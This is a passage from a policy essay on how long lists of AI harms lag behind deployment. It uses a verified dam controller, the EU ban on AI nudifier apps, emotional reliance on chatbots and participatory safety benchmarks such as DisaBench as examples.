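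Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait by deliberately opening and closing the gates at different speeds, or by using records from a similar dam. But a test release uses water and may strand fish, and a breeding season comes only once a year. The farmers' response is even harder to predict. They may pump differently once they learn how the new controller behaves, so data from before its installation can't fully show what they will do.

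Even a very fast proof therefore shortens the revision lag only to a limited extent. Suppose validation takes 12 months and the proof takes 2. If AI makes the proof ten times as fast, the total falls by 13 per cent, from 14 months to 12.2. A cap on gate speed needs no new model of the river, so the proof could take up almost all of the revision time, and AI could greatly reduce the total.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests treating verification as continuous calibration between a learned model and the real environment. An agent would track how well its model matched reality and rely on its guarantees only where it had enough data. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot's model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use that route. The verifier should mark the shortcut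 as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper is a research agenda without experimental results, and its approach would still require observations. But it could let the operator install a new controller early, limited to the gate movements that the data support.

Ammann also points out that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specification and the assumptions behind it. The maintainer of an open list of harms would therefore do the most good by putting any savings on proofs into thermometers, fish surveys and conversations with farmers.

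### Is cost a good reason to reject a petition?

Cost gives a maintainer a reason to refuse to add harms that the existing model can't express. For example, the earlier limit on closing speed has a net benefit of 100,000 dollars a year. That would cover a one-time cost of 50,000 dollars for adding the harm in six months, but a cost of 2 million dollars would take 20 years to recover, and a maintainer who compares costs and benefits might reasonably hesitate.

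But which of those prices applies depends largely on the variables the engineers chose. If they had included the river below the dam from the start, adding the fish might have cost 50,000 dollars. Refusing the petition because adding them now costs 2 million would make the families suffer for an omission they had no part in. It would also favour harms that resemble those already on the list, adding to the first list's other advantages. The operator should therefore normally bear the cost of extending the model, which would also give it a reason to build one that others can extend.

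This argument has limits. An operator facing a large bill might abandon verification if no regulator requires it, and the homes would lose their guarantee as well. Adding a harm can also make the model so large that no proof succeeds. In that case, the maintainer could keep the harm on the list, publish the failure, and use a simple cap or a human operator to protect the fish until the modellers find a better method.

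If the maintainer records a harm before setting a limit on it, it can use the time in between to find out what verifying the system again would cost. It could ask an independent engineer which variables are needed to describe the harm and whether they feed back into the existing ones, then publish the answer with a cost estimate. That would make it harder for an operator to present a cap on gate speed as a multi-year project.

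Grouping changes can also spread the cost. If retraining and rechecking the controller costs $400,000 regardless of how many harms are added, a yearly revision that adds four harms costs $100,000 per harm. But a harm accepted just after a revision would wait almost a year for the next one, and the average wait would be six months. Urgent harms would need an interim limit.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

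Makers of AI medical devices have a similar problem when they want to retrain a product after the regulator has approved it. Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to 2024 FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

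A plan for the reservoir could specify what happens when the maintainer tightens a limit, adds a harm that uses existing variables, or adds one that needs a new variable. For each type of change, it would name who collects the data, who pays, how accurate the model has to be, and what the controller may do in the meantime. The operator could also do some of the proofs early. If the verifier shows that the controller never lets the river fall by more than 5 centimetres an hour, the same proof covers every looser limit. The maintainer could then tighten the limit from 10 to 5 without waiting for re-verification.

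The FDA's plans would need two changes to suit an open list of harms. Device makers write these plans for improvements they already intend to make, but a petition may concern a harm nobody at the operator has thought of. The plan would therefore need to commit the operator to a procedure and a budget for dealing with unforeseen harms. The affected people should also have a say in the plan, since its deadlines and accuracy thresholds could decide the outcome of their petition before they file it.

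The fast route should also be limited to changes that weaken no existing protection. Otherwise an operator could write a plan that lets it raise the permitted rate of fall after a dry year, and the families might not learn of the change until they found dead fish again.

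## How far do lists of AI harms trail deployment?

On 2 December 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, almost nine years after journalists first reported the practice. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance on chatbots to its standard safety tests, two years and eight months after users of a companion app publicly described their distress. Many AI models are released and retired in less time than either change took.

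The lists in these cases are laws, research taxonomies and sets of test prompts, and none of them governs a verified system. Noticing a harm and agreeing to list it should take about as long for verified AI as it did in these cases. The later stages would probably take longer, because adding a harm to a test set requires only new prompts, while adding one to a verified system requires a variable for that harm and a new proof.

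### Two harms, stage by stage

| Stage | Emotional reliance on chatbots | AI-made intimate images in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| First credible reports | February 2023, from users | December 2017, from journalists |
| Recognition by someone able to act | August 2024, by OpenAI | May 2024, in an EU directive |
| Listing | December 2021, in a research taxonomy | July 2026, in the AI Act |
| Testing | October 2025, in OpenAI's plans for future models | Official guidelines still in draft in December 2026 |
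| Effect on deployed systems | Models released after October 2025 | From 2 December 2026, partial at first |

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms the user. In December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT came out, a DeepMind team led by Laura Weidinger published a taxonomy of risks from language models that included a version of this harm. The team warned that people might rely too much on systems that seem human.

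In February 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play, and many users grieved for a personality they felt they had lost. OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-4o named emotional reliance as a subject for further study in August 2024, three months after the model's release. OpenAI committed to testing for it 14 months later. By then, emotional reliance had been on a public list of harms for three years and ten months, so a faster listing procedure would have made little difference.

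The difficulty of measuring reliance was probably part of the problem. A tester can tell from one answer whether a model explains how to make a weapon, but reliance builds up over weeks. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. A developer can't easily repeat such a trial before every release. Testing how a model replies to someone who already shows signs of reliance is easier, but it doesn't show whether the model makes people reliant.

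For AI-generated intimate images, the long delay came before the harm was listed. Journalists reported in December 2017 that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos, and an app that undressed women in photographs appeared in 2019. In May 2024, the EU required its member states to criminalize creating and sharing such images. But the AI Act, which it adopted a month later, dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels.

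In early 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X. Mondaq's *Provisional Agreement Reached On AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) reports that a ban became a priority for the European Parliament and national governments after the scandal. They agreed on the ban on 7 May. Parliament approved the text in June, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the official journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but companies had another 128 days before the ban applied.

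The ban came about 11 months after the scandal, which is quick for EU legislation. Two things helped that a petitioner can't count on. Lawmakers were already discussing a bill to amend the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the rules. Some lawmakers were also victims themselves. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) mentions a study by a German think tank that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. By contrast, a dam's board members are unlikely to be among the people who fish its side channels.

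### What happened on the first day of the ban

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. Companies may not sell or use such systems in the EU, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Anyone can complain to the authorities or go to court.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Journalists tested ten of them with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

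The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the picture didn't show a real person. The ban covers images of "an identifiable natural person" made without that person's explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming they have consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real pictures people have donated.

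A formal specification would have the same difficulty. Suppose it must forbid a system from producing intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. The system receives a photograph and a ticked box, which can look the same whether or not the person consented. No rule based only on those inputs can forbid one case and permit the other, as with the reservoir's three variables. A verifier could still approve a system that never undresses anyone in a photograph. That rule would protect everyone, but it would also refuse adults who consent.

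Enforcement was also incomplete. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. The European Commission was still taking comments on its guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. It had also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, which may achieve more than pursuing each site separately. The first-day count shows that the date a rule starts to apply is a poor measure of when the revision lag ends, though it can't show how well the ban will work after a year.

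### Who can change the AI Act's lists

The AI Act lists prohibited practices separately from high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, which are legal but carry duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can add a high-risk use without new legislation. The use must fall within one of eight existing areas, which include employment, education and critical infrastructure, and pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period.

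Companion chatbots fit none of the eight areas. The EU would have to pass a law to list them, as it would to change the list of prohibitions. Only the Commission can formally propose such a law, although the Act requires it to review both lists every year.

Outsiders can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot compel one. Any resident can petition the European Parliament, and Parliament can ask the Commission to act. A citizens' initiative with a million valid signatures obliges the Commission to publish reasons for its decision. This comes close to the reasoned answer that a petition channel is meant to provide, but no fishing community could collect a million signatures. The Commission's new complaint tool is much easier to use, but it is for breaches of the Act, not harms the Act leaves out.

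Members of Parliament themselves introduced the ban on intimate images. UA.News credits the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak with starting it. Another Green, Sergey Lagodinsky, told Entrevue that the Commission had not done enough about the problem. Members could add the ban because the Commission had opened the law for a different purpose and could not stop others from amending its bill. A maintainer who wanted to avoid such amendments could refuse to open the list, as the gatekeeping model predicts.

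Reopening the law also weakened other parts of it. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the same amendments postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products to August 2028. Mondaq adds that AI functions that only assist users will no longer automatically count as high-risk safety components. Duties for uses that the EU listed in 2024 will therefore take effect more than three years after the listing. If a community gets a list reopened to add one protection, others may use the revision to delay existing ones.

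### Models that retire before the list catches up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT in October. If a model is in service for *S* months, the first report of a harm comes *r* months after its release, and the revision lag is *L* months, a new check reaches that model only if

*r* + *L* < *S*.

If a model is in use for six months and users report a harm in the second month, the maintainer has four months left to add that harm to the list. Every lag in the two cases was longer than that.

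| Lag | Months | Number of six-month model lives |
|---|---|---|
| From the Grok scandal to the ban | 11 | 1.8 |
| From OpenAI naming emotional reliance to its commitment to test | 14 | 2.3 |
| From the Replika reports to the same commitment | 32 | 5.3 |
| From the first reports of AI-made pornography to the ban | 108 | 18 |

GPT-4o was in service for about 21 months, longer than most models. It had prompted concern about emotional reliance, but OpenAI promised to test future models for this only after GPT-4o had been in service for 17 months, about four months before it was retired.

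Rapid replacement also has an advantage, because developers can check each new model against the current list. If nobody rechecks systems already in use, a newly listed harm goes unchecked for an average of half a service life, until the system is replaced. That is three months for a model replaced every six months, and five years for a gate controller replaced every ten years. Long-lived verified systems therefore need a rule requiring re-verification when the list changes, though chatbots can almost do without one.

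This advantage disappears when old models stay in circulation. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba lets anyone download. A developer can't retire copies that other people are running. Also, if a petitioner documents harm from one model and the developer replaces it before the maintainer decides, the developer can say the complaint no longer applies. The maintainer should keep the petition open until somebody has tested the replacement.

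### How the public lists are revised

Researchers at MIT started the AI Risk Repository in August 2024 by combining 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. They have updated it since, adding a subdomain for risks from interactions between AI agents. Members of the public can suggest missing sources, but the researchers decide what to include and work from published documents. They therefore can't add a harm that people have reported only to one another until somebody publishes a paper or report about it.

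The industry consortium MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a set of tests for chatbots. Its first full version, in December 2024, covered twelve hazards, including violent crime, defamation and self-harm, but not emotional reliance. A working group with members from companies, universities and civil society writes the categories. This process is more open than a single company's, but someone who wants to change the list has to take part in technical meetings over a long period.

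In August 2025, OpenAI reported a survey comparing public views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and where their rankings conflicted with the Model Spec, the company drew up possible changes. It adopted some and postponed others, but refused to let models tailor political content to individuals because it feared large-scale political targeting. Because OpenAI chose the prompts, the survey was better at settling known disagreements than at finding harms the company had missed.

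Most safety tests have the same limit. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they covered:

| What the test looks for | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers | 170 |
| New forms of risks that researchers already expect | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 |
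| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Only 72 of the tests specified which risks they covered. Yu and colleagues recommend what is essentially a petition channel for tests, with portals where outsiders can submit failures they have found. The maintainers would check each submission, include the valid ones in a numbered version and credit the contributors.

They also propose weighting test results by how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

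calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

In the paper's example, a model refuses 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful content, which make up 1.4 in every 1,000 requests, so users would get such content about 7 times in 100,000 requests. For sexual content, with a refusal rate of 84.8 per cent and 59.3 requests in 1,000, the formula gives about 9 in 1,000. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000, which does not follow from its figures.) The method would help a maintainer with a long queue decide what to test first. But it would push harms to small groups to the back of the queue, since few requests come from, say, blind people who want to cook.

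### What Reddit users reported

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms and summarised them. Without being given an existing taxonomy, it then sorted their subjects into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions.

They then compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It also contained several harms that the MIT list lacked. For example, gig workers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and employees described the extra work created when managers imposed AI tools that weren't ready.

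The clearest addition was grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5 per cent of the total, described it, and Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. Posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others denied wanting a friend, and complained that they had lost a tone they liked without being given a choice.

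Users and experts seem to notice different harms. More than 70 per cent of the posts concerned harm to the person writing, whereas Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they classified harmed people who had not been using the AI. Someone can easily report that a chatbot gave bad tax advice, but few people can trace a loss of political power to a particular product. A list built only from users' complaints would therefore miss harms spread thinly over a whole society.

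The method can also miss rarely mentioned harms, which matters for the exclusion critique. The language model reduced the posts to about 43,000 concepts, and the researchers built the taxonomy from the 20,000 most common ones. Rowe and colleagues found posts about some of the missing MIT topics, but too few for those topics to be included. Harm to twenty-five families below a dam would probably be left out for the same reason. A maintainer who used such a tool should also have someone read a sample of the rare concepts.

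The filter made mistakes too. The researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and found that 70 per cent of the accepted posts concerned AI harms. They report that the filter caught 97 per cent of relevant posts, but that figure comes from a sample in which half the posts were rejected, whereas the filter rejected about nine in ten of the whole collection. The reported figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that rate, the filter would have caught closer to 80 per cent of the relevant posts overall, though one post is too few for a reliable estimate.

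Rowe and colleagues argue that their method could shorten detection from months to days, because reactions to product changes appeared in the data within days. That seems possible, but they analysed the posts afterwards. Replika's users had described the same kind of grief in 2023, so information about this harm was available for more than two years before the surge of August 2025, but no maintainer had a duty to read it.

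### What disabled contributors added

Some harms produce no complaints because the person affected sees nothing wrong with the answer. Someone afraid to leave the house may ask a chatbot for everything that could go wrong outdoors and receive a complete, helpful-looking list that makes the fear worse. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) argue that user reports can't reveal such harms in time and that people with relevant experience have to define them beforehand.

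The Microsoft researchers held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Participants and safety testers looked for failures in AI models, and the failures were grouped into twelve categories over five more working sessions. Some categories would be hard for outsiders to guess, such as pity, advice to hide a disability, and answers that get worse once a user mentions one. The team then wrote 175 prompts and tested three models on them. Of the prompts, 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were meant to provoke a harmful answer.

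Pairs of annotators, drawn from a group of four with experience of disability, judged the 525 answers without knowing which model had written them. They disagreed on 143, and a fifth person decided those. Overall, 23.6 per cent of the answers counted as harmful. The rate for prompts about vision was 37.3 per cent, about twice the 17.5 per cent for neurodiversity and learning. In one example, a blind user asks how to cook an egg and the model tells them to touch the hot pan. Two automatic filters for toxic language caught only 1 and 2 per cent of the harmful answers.

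This is the best evidence so far that affected people can add harms to an AI safety test that its usual authors would miss. The annotators agreed fairly well about physical danger but hardly better than chance about pity. An experienced safety tester without experience of disability settled the disputes, and Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. A maintainer who needs a tie-breaker should choose someone from the affected group or record the disagreement.

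The work also trailed deployment. All three models dated from 2024 or 2025, so developers had newer ones in use when the results appeared in 2026. The prompts can be reused on new models, but people have to read and judge each new answer. The team deliberately did not release an automatic judge. Four readers could manage 525 answers once, but repeating that every six months for every model on the market would be much harder.

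### When participation is only for show

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, that companies can use participation to look fair without giving up any control, which they called "participation-washing". A company can say it consulted people who labeled data or answered a survey, even if they never learn what it did with their contributions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* likewise concludes that the communities AI harms most have too few ways to participate.

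Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can say in advance whom it will affect, and participants end up discussing values in the abstract. Suresh's team suggests a middle layer between the general model and each product, where people in one field, such as health care or journalism, could set shared rules and build shared tools. Their criticism applies less to a verified gate controller, which has one river and a known set of neighbours. Sloane's still applies in full, because a dam's operator has as much reason as any software company to hold a consultation for show.

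DisaBench partly answers the charge that safety specifications leave harms out, since disabled contributors could veto any category, but a veto can only remove harms from a list. The team kept a category only if contributors found it meaningful and testers could observe it in a model's answers, so harms that mattered to disabled people but did not show up in text were left out. To answer the charge fully, contributors would need the power to add a harm before anyone had worked out how to test for it.

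It also matters who takes part and what record they leave. The workshops recruited through a network for disabled employees, which leaves out people who may have no job because of the barriers in question. Kim and colleagues collected no data on individual contributions, which protects privacy but prevents outsiders from checking which categories came from the workshops. A maintainer could withhold names and still publish each proposal with its outcome. If no proposal that cost the operator money had succeeded after several years, the community would have good reason to call the process a formality.

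### Protecting people in the meantime

X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks of the scandal, while the ban took 11 months. A temporary limit can therefore take effect quickly when one company controls the system and has a reputation to protect. The nudifier sites had no such reason to act. For verified systems, the maintainer would need the power to impose a temporary limit, such as a cap on how fast the gates close, without the operator's agreement.

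Provisional limits can also harm people who have come to depend on a system. When Character.AI, a companion service, restricted users under 18 in October 2025, Rowe and colleagues recorded another increase in posts about grief. The restriction may still have been right, but Rowe and colleagues suggest advance notice, gradual withdrawal and a way for users to keep their conversations as remedies. A farm that had come to depend on a controller's regular releases of water would also need advance notice and gradual withdrawal.

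Staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group of users, exposes fewer people to an unknown harm. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic restricted its model Mythos because it worried that the model could help hackers, a danger it already knew about. Small trials are less likely to reveal a harm nobody has thought of. If one user in 10,000 suffers it, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case, and a trial would need about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance. Even a large trial would miss emotional reliance if it ended after two weeks. The first group should therefore include people who are likely to be vulnerable, if they agree, and the developer should follow some of them for months.

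Monitoring can reveal unlisted harms if regulators, like maintainers, keep the reports that fit no category. A regulator could add a box for such reports to its complaint form at almost no cost, then publish the number of similar reports every month. The form would still depend on people knowing that AI was involved, and many victims do not know this.

Of these protections, only compensation can help people after the harm has happened. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological damage, though ordinary grief over a lost companion would probably not qualify. A victim does not have to show that the AI Act lists the harm. A maker can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A public record of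 petitions would make that defence harder to use, because the maker could not easily claim that nobody had known.

Making the operator pay while a petition is pending would also give it a reason to act sooner. In the earlier example, the fish lost to fast closing are worth 100,000 dollars a year more than the water it saves. If the operator had to pay for those fish until the maintainer decided, it would probably switch to slow closing immediately, and the families would not have to wait for the list to be revised.
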